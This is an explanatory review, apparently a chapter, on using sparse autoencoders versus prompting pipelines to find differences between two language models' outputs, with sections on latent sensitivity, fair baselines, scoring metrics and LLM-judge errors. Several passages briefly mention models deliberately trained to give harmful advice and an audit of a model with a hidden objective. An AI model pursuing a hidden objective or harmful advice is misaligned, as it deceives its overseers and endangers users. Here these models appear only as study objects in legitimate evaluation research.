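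A label can correctly describe every text that activates a latent, even if the latent doesn't activate on many other texts that fit the label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a latent's sensitivity as the share of fitting texts that activate it. They collected 15 short extracts that activated a latent, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated it. They didn't show GPT-4.1-mini a label, so a bad label couldn't affect the result.

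Tian and colleagues tested an SAE with about a million latents on the small model Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of these had 0.2 or less. People rated 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from the originals, against 83% of real activating texts. The language model had therefore written suitable texts, and the latents had failed to respond to them. The researchers excluded latents that were very rare or didn't respond to shortened extracts, so the figures may not apply to latents that need a long context.

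Average sensitivity was lower in SAEs with more latents. This makes it harder to choose an SAE, because a larger one covers more concepts but its latents tend to miss more cases.

If a latent misses the same share of cases in both sets, it understates the difference. Suppose 40% of A's answers and 20% of B's have some property. A latent with a sensitivity of 0.5 is active on 20% and 10%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10, and the latent may drop out of the top 200. Uneven misses are worse because they can create a difference that doesn't exist. If 30% of both models' answers have the property, but the latent catches 90% of A's cases and only 40% of B's, it is active on 27% and 12%, and the pipeline reports a false 15-point difference. Uneven misses can easily happen when two models express the same thing in different words.

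A small change in wording can deactivate a latent. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compared prompts containing a noun with versions that added an adjective, and found latents that were active on the noun alone but not on the longer phrase. These latents' labels were only slightly less reliable than those of latents that stayed active, so checking label quality does little to identify the problem.

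### Feature absorption

Some misses follow a pattern called feature absorption. An SAE might have one latent for mathematics and another for algebra. All algebra is mathematics, so both should be active on an equation. But training rewards the SAE for using few latents, so the algebra latent can come to represent the mathematical part as well, and the mathematics latent then does not activate on algebra.

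This can reverse a finding. Suppose 30% of A's answers contain algebra and another 10% contain other mathematics, while 5% of B's answers contain algebra and another 25% contain other mathematics. A uses more mathematics overall, by 40% to 30%. But a mathematics latent that ignores algebra is active on 10% of A's answers and 25% of B's, so the pipeline's results would show B using more mathematics.

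The relabelling step may reveal the gap if algebra happens to appear among the ten inactive examples. A more reliable check is to have a language model look for mathematics in the texts where the latent is inactive. If it finds many mathematical texts, the label is too broad, or the latent is missing cases for some other reason.

### Missing concepts

An SAE may lack a latent for a concept because it has too few latents, as with the Croatian texts, or because the concept was rare in its training data. Jiang and colleagues found that their SAE, trained on chat, worked best for searching general text and text from language models. In a search of biology abstracts for data collected in natural settings, the nearest latent was about the contrast between artificial and natural conditions, and the SAE did much worse than an embedding method that used a language model to expand the query.

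If an SAE lacks a concept, nothing in the list of hypotheses will show that it is missing, whereas a wrong label at least appears there. Before relying on an SAE for unfamiliar material, a researcher can search its labels for concepts that ought to be there. Planting some texts with a known property and checking whether the pipeline finds them is also worthwhile, although a pipeline that finds one property may miss another.

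### Latents that respond to surface words

A latent can also separate two sets of texts for a less interesting reason than its label suggests. Models that reason step by step often write "wait" before correcting themselves. A latent that activates on the word "wait" will activate more often in their answers, and a language model may well label it "reconsidering an earlier step".

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. In their simplified model, an activation on reasoning text is

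$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue such as "wait", and $g$ is a random mixture of many other directions that represents the varied ways of reasoning. The SAE has a latent for every direction and pays the usual penalty $\lambda$ on active entries. The best solution then moves every entry towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it would cross over.

For example, let $a = b = 1$, with 100 directions in the mixture and $\lambda = 0.4$. The cue and the mixture are equally strong in total, but each direction in the mixture has a typical size of only 0.1. The cue survives at 0.8, while about 95 of the mixture's 100 entries become zero, so the sparse description keeps the word but loses most of the reasoning. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK, but they present the model as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train.

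The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each, the researchers took 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary web texts, each 64 tokens long. As in the discovery pipeline, they recorded each latent's maximum activation across the tokens of each text. They ranked the latents by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within each group, and kept the top 100. Other studies had used similar methods to identify "reasoning features".

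They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each latent into ordinary text. In one version they added three single tokens, and in others they added short phrases or included some of the words that usually came before them. Between 45% and 90% of the latents, depending on the combination, became significantly more active. That range includes effects as small as $d = 0.2$ and counts the best result from several ways of inserting words. For the three main models, 23% to 66% of the latents showed a large effect ($d$ of at least 0.8).

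The researchers further tested 248 of the latents that didn't respond to inserted words. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each latent responded to, then had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, both ordinary text that strongly activated the latent and paraphrases of reasoning text that barely activated it. None of the 248 was classified as a genuine reasoning latent, and 236 of these classifications were made with high confidence. Many of the latents responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

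Zero out of 248 is a striking result, but the standard was strict, since a capable language model with ten attempts could probably fool many useful detectors. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many latents, which a test of single latents wouldn't detect. Still, the latents came from the same kind of comparison the discovery pipeline makes, so a large difference in frequency is weak evidence for an abstract label.

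In Kempf and colleagues' study, the SAE method described a model trained to give harmful advice as using more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harm. A hypothesis like this suggests that the latents activate on particular words. To check, a researcher can add those words to unrelated texts and paraphrase relevant ones to remove them. If the latent's activation depends on the words, the researcher should describe the finding as one about the words. It may still be true and useful, as with the pipes and hyphens in Gemini's tables.

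### Chunk-level SAEs

Two papers from 2026 address the problem by changing what the SAE learns from. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average a model's activations over a whole message before training the SAE:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. Details that vary from token to token tend to cancel out, while the topic and tone remain. One of their examples is a chatbot's claim that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The ordinary SAE's latents identified digits and numerical reasoning. The turn-averaged SAE also had latents for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle. The researchers chose such examples by hand to show the contrast. They also found that taking an ordinary latent's maximum over a message captured its general character much less reliably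 than adding up the latent's values, which is a reason to question the maximum in the discovery pipeline.

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) extended this to chunks of 32 to 512 tokens from any kind of text. Its Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average activation of the chunk it receives. The Cross-Chunk SAE predicts the average activation of a neighbouring chunk, which favours information the two chunks share over their exact wording. The Joint-Chunk SAE does both. The researchers trained all three on Qwen3.5-9B, along with two token-level SAEs, using the same billion tokens and 65,536 latents for each.

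A judge examined 1,000 random latents from each SAE and counted those with a consistent meaning that no simple rule about words or formatting could explain. 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's latents met this standard, compared with 17.2% for a standard token-level SAE. Cross-Chunk was best at matching passages from the same document that had few words in common. It ranked the right passage in the top five of 749 candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the better of the two token-level SAEs.

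Wang and colleagues also ran the surface-word test on backtracking, which means abandoning a plan and trying another. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" is backtracking without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word but isn't backtracking. On passages rewritten to remove the cue words, the latent chosen from Mean-Chunk detected 66% of cases, while the latents chosen from the token-level SAEs detected under 5%.

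That gap probably overstates the general advantage, because the rewriting deliberately removed words that had activated the token-level SAEs. On the original passages, one of those SAEs had the best detection rate across five kinds of reasoning. But the test reflects a real need, because a search for backtracking should also find cases that don't use the usual words.

To use this approach for discovery, a researcher would need an SAE trained on averaged activations. Der and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE rebuilt these with more than three times the error of one trained on them. Training theirs took about an hour and a half on four H100 graphics processors, for a model with seven billion parameters. The rest of the pipeline could stay much the same, with a count of messages or chunks and labels based on whole passages. But Wang and colleagues tested searching, classification, reasoning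 detection and steering, not comparisons between two models' answers. Averaging over a whole answer may also hide brief differences, such as a short offer of further help at the end of one model's long answers, which the maximum over tokens will keep.

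## Building a prompting baseline that is a fair rival

Published comparisons use prompting methods that range from a single question to pipelines with as many steps as the SAE pipeline. An SAE that beats the single question may lose to the multi-step prompting pipeline, so anyone judging a claim that SAEs won needs to know which prompting method was used.

### One prompt for everything

The simplest baseline is to put both sets of texts into one prompt and ask a model how they differ. Jiang and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 on collections that differed in one known way, such as film genre or tone, and it did about as well as their SAE or better. This baseline is therefore enough when the texts have a single large difference.

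Larger jobs run into the context limit, the amount of text a model can take in at once. If the average answer is 500 tokens long, two models' answers to 1,000 prompts come to a million tokens, which roughly fills the context window of Gemini 2.5 Flash before the prompts are added. Even when everything fits, the result can depend on the order of the texts. Jiang and colleagues found that a prompted model could miss a planted pattern after they shuffled the collection. Language models are also bad at counting across thousands of texts. A model may detect that one set has more tables, but if the real shares are 12% and 9%, it can only estimate them roughly. The SAE pipeline does keep a count, although its latents may miss cases.

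### Proposing from a few texts, checking on many

In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) put only five texts from each group into a prompt because GPT-3 accepted just 2,048 tokens. Ten texts are weak evidence for a claim about thousands, so they split the job in two. GPT-3 proposed 60 descriptions, such as "is more positive", from many different small samples. A second model, the verifier, then checked each description on 400 random pairs of texts, and the researchers kept the five that did best.

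The verifier answers whether one text fits a description $s$ better than another. It answers twice, with the texts in both orders, and the pipeline combines the answers:

$$\hat{h}_s(x_1, x_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(s, x_1, x_0) - V(s, x_0, x_1) + 1\big)$$

$V$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A verifier that answers yes in both orders gives a score of ½, the same as guessing, so a bias towards the first text can't make a description look good.

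Checking made a large difference, so a comparison that leaves it out tests a much weaker form of prompting. The researchers tested their system on 54 classification datasets for which people had already described the positive class. With a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 and no verifier, one of the top five descriptions came close to a human one on only 4 datasets. Adding the verifier raised this to 17. Training GPT-3 for the task raised it to 33, and using a larger model raised it to 41.

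A difference between two collections of text can be true but useless. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, give the example of someone who wants to know how the style of high-scoring essays differs from that of low-scoring ones. "Achieves higher scores" is true of the high-scoring essays but doesn't describe their style. The researchers therefore include the user's goal in the prompt, which made their system's proposals relevant 31% more often. They also withhold half of each collection from the system, so that evaluators can check the findings on texts that weren't used to produce them.

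*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system for comparing chatbots. GPT-4o reads five prompts at a time, each with both chatbots' answers, and lists ways in which the answers differ, such as a formal versus a friendly tone. Each batch yields five to ten differences, and the lists overlap a lot between batches. The system embeds and clusters the differences, and GPT-4o then cuts the list to about ten. Two cheaper models judge each difference on a validation set, and the system drops differences that the judges rarely agree on or that barely distinguish the chatbots.

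VibeCheck then searches for differences it missed. It trains a simple classifier to predict from the surviving differences which chatbot wrote which answer, then asks GPT-4o what other differences appear in the pairs that the classifier gets wrong. When Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the classifier was right 69% of the time after one round and 80% after three. It was right 72% of the time with a generic list of ten common differences between chatbots, which GPT-4o wrote without seeing any answers. A study that stopped after one round would have found reading the answers slightly worse than not reading them, and so would have underrated prompting.

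The system reads only 20 prompts in each round, though. A behaviour that appears in 2% of answers will be missing from a random sample of that size about two times in three. Dunlap and colleagues also warn that repeated runs give different lists. They compared the system's findings with differences between human and ChatGPT answers, which 200 people had helped to identify. The system found most of these differences but missed that ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts. They attribute this omission to a weakness in GPT-4o. Three of the system's ten findings were versions of "ChatGPT gives longer, more detailed answers".

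### Listing the differences for every prompt

Jiang and colleagues adapted the discovery stage of VibeCheck for their two main baselines. They left out the repeated rounds and had Gemini 2.5 Flash list the differences for every prompt rather than for a small sample. The model reads only one prompt's answers at a time, which avoids the context limit. This method produces thousands of short descriptions, which must then be reduced to ten hypotheses.

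In one of the baselines, Gemini summarizes the descriptions from 100 prompts at a time, with a rough frequency for each pattern ("seen in 20% of examples"), and then merges the summaries into at most ten hypotheses. Rare patterns can easily get lost. If a behaviour appears in 3% of answers, each batch contains about three mentions of it among hundreds of other descriptions. Gemini may leave it out of every summary, and the final prompt will then omit a behaviour that occurred 30 times. The frequencies are also a language model's estimates, and the merging step combines estimates from ten summaries.

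The other baseline embeds the descriptions and uses k-means, a standard algorithm, to divide them into a fixed number of clusters, in this case ten. Gemini then reads the five descriptions nearest each cluster's centre and names the cluster. Every description has to go into one of the ten clusters, however badly it fits, so a cluster can contain several unrelated differences, and the five descriptions Gemini reads may not represent the rest.

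Jiang and colleagues suggest that their baselines did worse in complicated comparisons because summarizing and clustering compress the information, and because it is hard to describe a difference briefly while keeping what is distinctive about it. An SAE avoids some of these problems because it uses the same list of latents for every text, so the pipeline can add them up without first deciding which descriptions mean the same thing.

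### The improved pipeline

Kempf and colleagues kept the listing, clustering and naming stages but changed the clustering method. Gemini 2.5 Flash again lists the differences for each of 1,000 prompts and records which model shows each property more strongly. The rest of the pipeline has five steps.

The first is to replace "Model A" and "Model B" in every description with the same placeholder, and record which model each description named. Suppose 160 descriptions say that A is more verbose and 140 say that B is. If the names stay in, the embeddings may separate these into two unanimous clusters, and the pipeline would report both that A is more verbose and that B is. With the placeholder, all 300 descriptions can fall into one cluster, and the record shows that the models hardly differ.

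An embedding model then turns each description into a list of thousands of numbers. Clustering works poorly on lists this long because the distances between points become too similar to reveal groups. The pipeline therefore applies PCA, which keeps the 128 directions along which the descriptions vary most. It then applies UMAP, which reduces these to 30 dimensions while trying to keep neighbouring points close together.

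HDBSCAN clusters the descriptions by finding regions where points are densely packed. It determines the number of clusters from the data and leaves stray points out. This fixes the main faults of k-means with ten clusters, because a small but distinct group of descriptions can form its own cluster and odd remarks about single answers can stay unclustered.

Gemini is then prompted to write one hypothesis per cluster, which must state the theme that the descriptions share and be specific enough to test on new text. No later step merges the hypotheses into a list of ten, where common differences could displace rare ones.

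Finally, the pipeline works out which model each hypothesis describes. If $n_A$ descriptions in a cluster named model A and $n_B$ named model B, the hypothesis goes to the model with more, and the pipeline discards the cluster unless

$$\frac{\max(n_A, n_B)}{n_A + n_B} \ge 0.65$$

This replaces a language model's judgement of the direction with a count. In the verbosity example, the larger share is 53%, so the cluster is discarded.

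The 65% rule is crude because it doesn't account for cluster size. If the two models didn't differ and each description named one of them at random, a cluster of 20 would still pass about a quarter of the time, while a cluster of 100 would pass less than once in 200. The rule also discards a cluster of 1,000 that splits 60 to 40, which almost certainly reflects a real difference. A statistical test would handle both cases better. Opposite wordings could also distort the count. "A is more concise" and "B is more verbose" agree with each other, but if they land in the same cluster, they count as votes for different models.

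Kempf and colleagues don't test the steps separately, so it's unclear which matters most. Removing names and doing the final count seem the most valuable, since they correct errors that would otherwise produce false findings.

Clustering cannot recover a difference that Gemini never listed. If one model uses a common word slightly more often than the other, Gemini will not list this, because no single pair of answers makes it look worth mentioning. An SAE with a suitable latent would register the difference in its counts. Prompting does better when a reader can easily see the difference but no latent corresponds to it.

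### What makes a comparison fair

Both methods should start from the same information. Kempf and colleagues gave both the users' prompts as well as the answers. Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini the prompts when it listed differences but did not give them to the SAE's reader model, which put the SAE at a disadvantage.

Other details of that study favoured the SAE. When Jiang and colleagues compared one model with nine others, they asked Gemini for properties found in that model's answer but in none of the other nine. Suppose the model asks a clarifying question in 40% of its answers and each of the others does so in 10%. If the models do so independently, the chance that none of the nine asks one on a given prompt is $0.9^9$, or about 39%. Gemini could then list the difference on only about 16% of prompts, whereas the SAE pipeline would compare 40% with 10%. The study also scored hypotheses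 by how much more often a property appeared in the model's answers than in its nearest rival's, which is very close to how the SAE pipeline selects latents but broader than what Gemini was asked to find.

The number of hypotheses matters as much. Suppose that a method can find 40 true differences between two models. The ten largest average 25 percentage points and the other 30 average 5. If the method reports only the top ten, its average is 25 points. If it reports all 40, the average is

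$$\frac{10 \times 25 + 30 \times 5}{40} = 10$$

The method's score has fallen by more than half, even though the method hasn't changed and every additional finding is true. Other measures reward the longer list. If each hypothesis independently picks out a random 3% of answers, 10 hypotheses cover about 26% of the answers and 40 cover about 70%. A longer list also has more chances to include a behaviour the researchers planted. A study that allowed one method 10 hypotheses and the other 40 could therefore make either method win by its choice of measure. This is why Kempf and colleagues raised the SAE's limit from 10 to 40.

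Methods with the same limit on hypotheses can still produce lists of different lengths. Jiang and colleagues allowed each method at most ten hypotheses, but k-means with ten clusters always produces ten, however weak the last few are. For the SAE's findings, they told Gemini to ignore doubtful latents and said it didn't need to reach ten. An SAE list of six good hypotheses will have a better average than a list of the same six plus four bad ones.

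The same language model should write up both sets of findings, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in both studies. Otherwise, better writing could make a worse method look good. The choice of model still affects the comparison, because prompting uses the model to notice the differences as well as to describe them. A stronger model would probably help prompting more than the SAE, so an SAE's lead over prompting with Gemini 2.5 Flash may not hold with a newer model.

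The findings should also have the same form. Kempf and colleagues had Gemini rewrite all the hypotheses in a consistent style, in case a judge preferred one method's usual wording. Zhong and colleagues took a similar precaution in 2023 by not telling human evaluators which system had produced a finding. But restyling doesn't separate claims that a method has combined. One of the SAE's hypotheses in Kempf and colleagues' study joined heavier use of pronouns with a tendency to promote aggressive growth strategies. If an answer does only one of these, a judge can't correctly say whether the hypothesis fits. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues prevented this problem by cutting off each of GPT-3's descriptions at the first comma or full stop.

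Tuning effort is the hardest thing to equalize. Kantamneni and colleagues call for testing interpretability methods against strong baselines, and their own work showed that an SAE's advantage can easily disappear once somebody improves the alternative. Prompting's advantage can disappear in the same way. Kempf and colleagues redesigned the clustering for their prompting method but used the same public SAE as Jiang and colleagues, with the same maximum over tokens. A different SAE, or one trained on averaged activations, might have done better. In a fair study, researchers would report how many versions of each pipeline they tried and choose between them on data not used for the final scores.

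### What a strong baseline proves

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a simple method matches an SAE. In the exchange under Smith and colleagues' announcement, Marks argued that such a result weakens the evidence that SAEs in particular are useful, because the task was less impressive than it seemed. He thinks it also suggests that interpretability as a whole matters less, because tasks on which interpretability beats simpler methods are rarer than people thought.

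If a plain prompt can also do a task, an SAE's success at it is weaker evidence that SAEs have special value, though the SAE's finding is still true. Suppose a researcher thinks an SAE would succeed at a task with probability 0.9 if SAEs have special value, and 0.1 if they don't. Success then favours special value by 9 to 1. If a plain prompt turns out to do the task too, the task was easy, and even an SAE with nothing special about it might have succeeded with probability 0.8. The same success now favours special value by only 9 to 8.

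Marks thinks that how far to change each belief depends on the kind of baseline. In an audit of a model with a hidden objective, semantic search of the training data worked well as a substitute for SAEs. He takes this almost entirely as evidence against the need for interpretability, because it showed that training data are easier to understand without it than he had realised. When linear probes also found misleading patterns in datasets, as SAEs do, he mostly moved the credit from SAEs to probes, as another interpretability method. He counts a probe as interpretability only if somebody examines the direction it has learned. A probe that only classifies texts is an ordinary baseline, and if it beats an SAE, interpretability as a whole should lose some credit.

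He applied this to his own method for removing gender from a classifier of professions. Deleting gendered words also worked well, which made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder cases. He still thought that few other techniques could do the same job without labelled examples.

One commenter agreed with most of this but was less willing to downgrade interpretability. The commenter wrote that methods using only a model's inputs and outputs can answer many questions about its behaviour today, but may not always be able to. In the meantime, the commenter argued, researchers should always try strong baselines and get excited only when interpretability helps with a problem that those baselines handle poorly. Marks replied that he attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems. He expected most of the value to come from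 overseeing what a model computes when no data can isolate the part that matters. Another commenter doubted that this situation would arise often if people put as much work into creating data as into interpretability.

Kempf and colleagues' prompting method uses no activations, yet it tied with their SAE. By Marks's reasoning, this counts against interpretability in general, not only against SAEs. That seems right for comparing texts, but not much beyond that. Their SAE was applied only to Llama's activations as Llama processed the models' answers, so the tie is very little evidence about SAEs applied to the model under study.

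A tie can count in an SAE's favour. Smith and colleagues had decided that an SAE which came close to a good baseline would be promising if it worked in a substantially different way. Two methods with equal scores may make different mistakes, in which case someone who can run both will find more than with either alone.

A baseline built after a problem is known can show that a simple method could have found it, but not whether anyone would have thought to look. A researcher who deletes gendered words, for example, already knows that gender is the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression could also expose the faults in their datasets, but they had first noticed those faults through SAE latents. Kempf and colleagues' pipeline is stronger evidence in this respect because its instructions don't specify what differences to expect.

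## Scoring the findings

Discovery tasks usually have no answer key, so researchers either plant a difference and see whether the method recovers it, or check each of the method's hypotheses against new text. Zhong and colleagues did both in 2023. They describe the planted test as cheap and automatic but possibly a poor guide to real use, and the check on new text as more realistic but subjective and expensive.

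### Planting a known answer

For their planted test, Zhong and colleagues had a language model write pairs of text collections that differed in two ways. One collection might be mostly about sports and entirely in English, and the other mostly about art and entirely in French. The researchers told the system that the user wanted to compare topics, so "is sports-related" was the right answer and the difference in language was a distractor. Another language model marked the system's answer correct only if it was equivalent to the right one, not just similar. The best version of the system, which used GPT-4 with the user's goal and a checking step, was right on 27% of the 300 problems.

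Jiang and colleagues scored their planted tests more leniently. They used surface similarity, a measure they adapted from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the HypotheSAEs method. A language model compared the reported difference with the planted one and gave 1 if they meant the same thing, 0.5 if they were related and 0 if they were unrelated. Its answers varied, so the researchers asked it five times and averaged the scores.

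The leniency comes from the judge's instructions. In one example from Jiang and colleagues' prompt, the topic of sports counts as the same as the topic of sports teams recruiting new members, though the second is far narrower. In another, "Korean" and "archaic and poetic diction" count as related, so a nearly useless answer can still earn half a point. When an answer lists several items, the judge must score the closest one. This may have helped the SAE, because Jiang and colleagues scored its top five latents but asked GPT-5 for only the biggest difference.

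A finding can also score low because the reference answer is poorly worded. For the "organized" tone, Jiang and colleagues list an instruction to write the answer as an FAQ. The latent about "Q/A transition points" matched this planted change almost exactly, but it scored only 0.5 out of 1 because they had summarized the change as "organized".

A stricter measure applies the reported difference to held-out texts and compares the result with the true labels:

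$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$F_1$ is $2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)$, where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are, as before, the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses. In one of Movva and colleagues' tests, the planted topic was roads in the north-eastern United States and their method reported highways in New York State. The two topics are related by surface similarity, however many articles they share, but $F_1$ depends on that number. If 60 out of 100 articles about north-eastern roads were about New York highways, $F_1$ would be 120/160, or 0.75. If only 10 were, it would be 20/110, or 0.18.

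Surface similarity and $F_1$ can rank methods differently. Movva and colleagues planted five topics in a collection of about 21,000 legislative bills. BERTopic, a standard program that groups texts by topic, scored higher than HypotheSAEs on surface similarity (0.88 to 0.78) but lower on $F_1$ (0.65 to 0.67). Neither lead is large. With five topics, changing one of the judge's verdicts from "same" to "related" would shift surface similarity by 0.10.

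Planted differences are usually bigger than real ones. At least 60% of the texts in Zhong and colleagues' collections had the planted topic, whereas a worrying behaviour in a new model might appear in 3% of its answers. Researchers also plant differences they can easily name, which are probably easier than average for a language model to report.

Some planted tests use a model organism, a model that researchers have trained to have a certain behaviour. The training usually changes other things too, such as the length of the model's answers. These side effects are real, but a method gets no credit for finding them. The planted behaviour may also barely appear in the texts, as Kempf and colleagues found with a model trained to assume that its users are women. In that case, a failure to find the behaviour reveals little about the method.

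### Frequency and accuracy

Without a planted answer, researchers have to test whatever the method reports. Kempf and colleagues generated hypotheses from answers to 1,000 prompts and tested them on answers to another 500, because a pattern in the original answers might be a coincidence. Jiang and colleagues tested their hypotheses on the same answers they generated them from. This inflates the scores of any method that searches for large differences, since some of the differences it selects will be partly due to chance. With 1,000 answers, the effect is small for a gap of 20 percentage points but serious for a gap of two.

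Each hypothesis in Kempf and colleagues' study states that one model does something more than the other. For hypothesis $h$ and the $i$th pair of answers, the LLM judge's choice becomes a verdict $J(h, i)$:

- 1 if the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names
- −1 if it picks the other model
- 0 if it picks neither.

Frequency is the share of the $n$ pairs in which the judge picks either model, and accuracy is how often it picks the right one when it does:

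$$f = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } J \neq 0}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{acc} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } J = 1}{\text{number of pairs with } J \neq 0}$$

Jiang and colleagues had instead reported a single number, the judge-verified frequency difference. In terms of $J$, the equivalent is the share of pairs with a verdict of 1 minus the share with a verdict of −1. The first share is $f \times \mathrm{acc}$ and the second is $f \times (1 - \mathrm{acc})$, so the difference is

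$$f \times (2 \times \mathrm{acc} - 1)$$

Kempf and colleagues separated the two parts because very different findings can have the same frequency difference. Suppose one hypothesis is "A uses more tables", another is "A is more formal", and the judge's verdicts on 500 pairs are as follows.

| | "A uses more tables" | "A is more formal" |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks A | 50 | 275 |
| Judge picks B | 0 | 225 |
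| Judge picks neither | 450 | 0 |
| Frequency | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Frequency difference | 0.10 × (2 × 1.00 − 1) = 0.10 | 1.00 × (2 × 0.55 − 1) = 0.10 |

The finding about tables is rare but completely reliable. The finding about formality might be due to chance, since a judge that tossed a coin for every pair would pick A at least 275 times in about 1 of every 70 attempts. With 40 such hypotheses, the chance that at least one would reach 275 by luck is over 40%.

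A method that reported only findings like the one about tables would score higher on accuracy than a method that reported only findings like the one about formality, but lower on frequency. The two would tie on frequency difference. Similarly, in the Gemini comparison, the SAE's hypotheses were more accurate and the prompting method's were more abstract. Rankings of SAEs themselves also depend on the score used. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs and ranked them by how well labels predicted their latents' activity and by how well the SAEs steered a model. The two rankings agreed on which SAE was better in only about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

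The name "frequency" is slightly misleading, because Kempf and colleagues' judge compares two answers and reports which shows more of a behaviour. If models A and B both use headings in every answer but A always uses a few more, this judge could pick A every time, giving a frequency difference of 1. Jiang and colleagues' judge checks each answer separately, so it would find headings in 100% of both models' answers, a difference of zero. Comparing two answers is better for differences of degree, while judging them separately shows how common a behaviour is, so numbers from the two kinds of judge aren't comparable.

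For some findings, a researcher can check the judge with a simple script. Kempf and colleagues' judge marked a difference in table use in 11.4% of the held-out pairs, and a search for table syntax showed that tables had become 13.2 percentage points more common. This agreement is reassuring, but tables are about the easiest thing for a judge to spot.

### Interestingness and abstraction level

A finding can be true and still not be worth reading. Kempf and colleagues had three language models rate how interesting each hypothesis was from 1 to 5, then averaged the ratings. They prompted the models to assume the hypothesis was true and consider whether it would matter, whether it was surprising, and whether it suggested something to do next. A high rating is therefore not evidence that a hypothesis is true, and an interesting false hypothesis can waste more time than a dull true one.

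The ratings also depend heavily on wording. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" scored 2.67. The SAE's hypothesis, that the model uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm, scored 4.33. Anyone deciding whether to release the model would surely care more about the first hypothesis. Human ratings are not much more reliable. Three of Zhong and colleagues' researchers agreed only moderately when they rated hypotheses for relevance to a user's goal, which is a simpler question than interestingness.

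The same three models score abstraction level on the same scale. Hypotheses about single words or punctuation marks score 1, those about sentences or paragraphs score 3, and those about a model's whole manner of responding score 5. The prompt includes a suggested test, which is how much text a person would have to read to check the hypothesis. In the Gemini comparison, "uses tables" scored 3 and the version about pipes and hyphens scored 1.33.

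A higher level of abstraction isn't necessarily better. "Produces better responses" is very abstract and tells a developer almost nothing, while a claim about pipes and hyphens is easy to verify. Since the models rate only the wording, a researcher could raise an SAE's score without discovering anything new by adding a final prompt that rewords its findings more abstractly. Changing "pipes and hyphens" to "tables" would be correct, but changing "says 'wait' more often" to "reconsiders its earlier steps" might make a true finding false.

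### Scores for a whole list

Three other measures describe a method's whole list of hypotheses. The acceptance rate is the share of hypotheses that the judge accepts based on the same answers that produced them. Kempf and colleagues use it to check consistency, and they discard hypotheses when the judge's verdicts point to the wrong model. This check is easy to pass. If a hypothesis only needs more verdicts for it than against it, one with no truth in it will pass about half the time.

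Discarding hypotheses also affects the other scores, because the researchers compute frequency and accuracy only for the hypotheses that remain. In one experiment, only 15 SAE hypotheses remained. A method that proposes 40 hypotheses and has 25 discarded can have a higher average accuracy than one that keeps all 40, even though its user would have to read many more bad hypotheses. Accuracy and acceptance rate should therefore be read together.

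Jiang and colleagues' verification rate is the share of hypotheses for which a judge finds a frequency difference of more than one percentage point. Suppose two models both show a behaviour in 20% of their answers. If the answers vary independently, samples of 1,000 from each model will differ by more than one point in the predicted direction nearly three times in ten. A good share of a method's hypotheses could therefore be verified by chance.

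Coverage is the share of answers for which at least one hypothesis is true of the target model's answer and not of the other model's. It is meant to show how much of a model's distinctive behaviour the list captures, but nothing is subtracted for cases that go the other way. Take ten unrelated properties, each of which appears in 20% of both models' answers. For any one property, the target's answer has it and the other lacks it in 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, of pairs. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten is

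$$1 - 0.84^{10} \approx 0.83$$

Coverage is 83% even though the models don't differ at all. Computing it in the opposite direction would expose this, because the result would also be 83%.

The method that scores best on average frequency difference may not score best on coverage. When Jiang and colleagues compared two sets of answers at a time, the SAE did better on average difference, but its coverage was similar to or slightly worse than the prompting methods'.

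### What judges get wrong

Nearly all of these scores depend on an LLM judge. Kempf and colleagues give an example in which Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether two answers about packing for Morocco assumed that the reader was a woman. One said it was polite, "especially for women, to dress modestly", and the other recommended "modest clothing, especially for women". Both mentioned covering shoulders and knees. The judge labelled only the first as assuming a female reader, explaining that the second was only giving cultural advice to female travellers. That explanation applies equally well to the first.

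The judge was also inconsistent about advice not to walk alone in the dark, which it sometimes treated as advice for women and sometimes as advice for anyone. On English prompts, a newer judge, Gemini 3 Flash, and the original judge gave different results for which of two models assumed a female user more often.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of such errors on a yes-or-no judge. Let $\theta$ be the true share of answers with a property, $q_1$ the share of these that the judge catches, and $q_0$ the share of the other answers that it correctly rejects. The judge will then report the share

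$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

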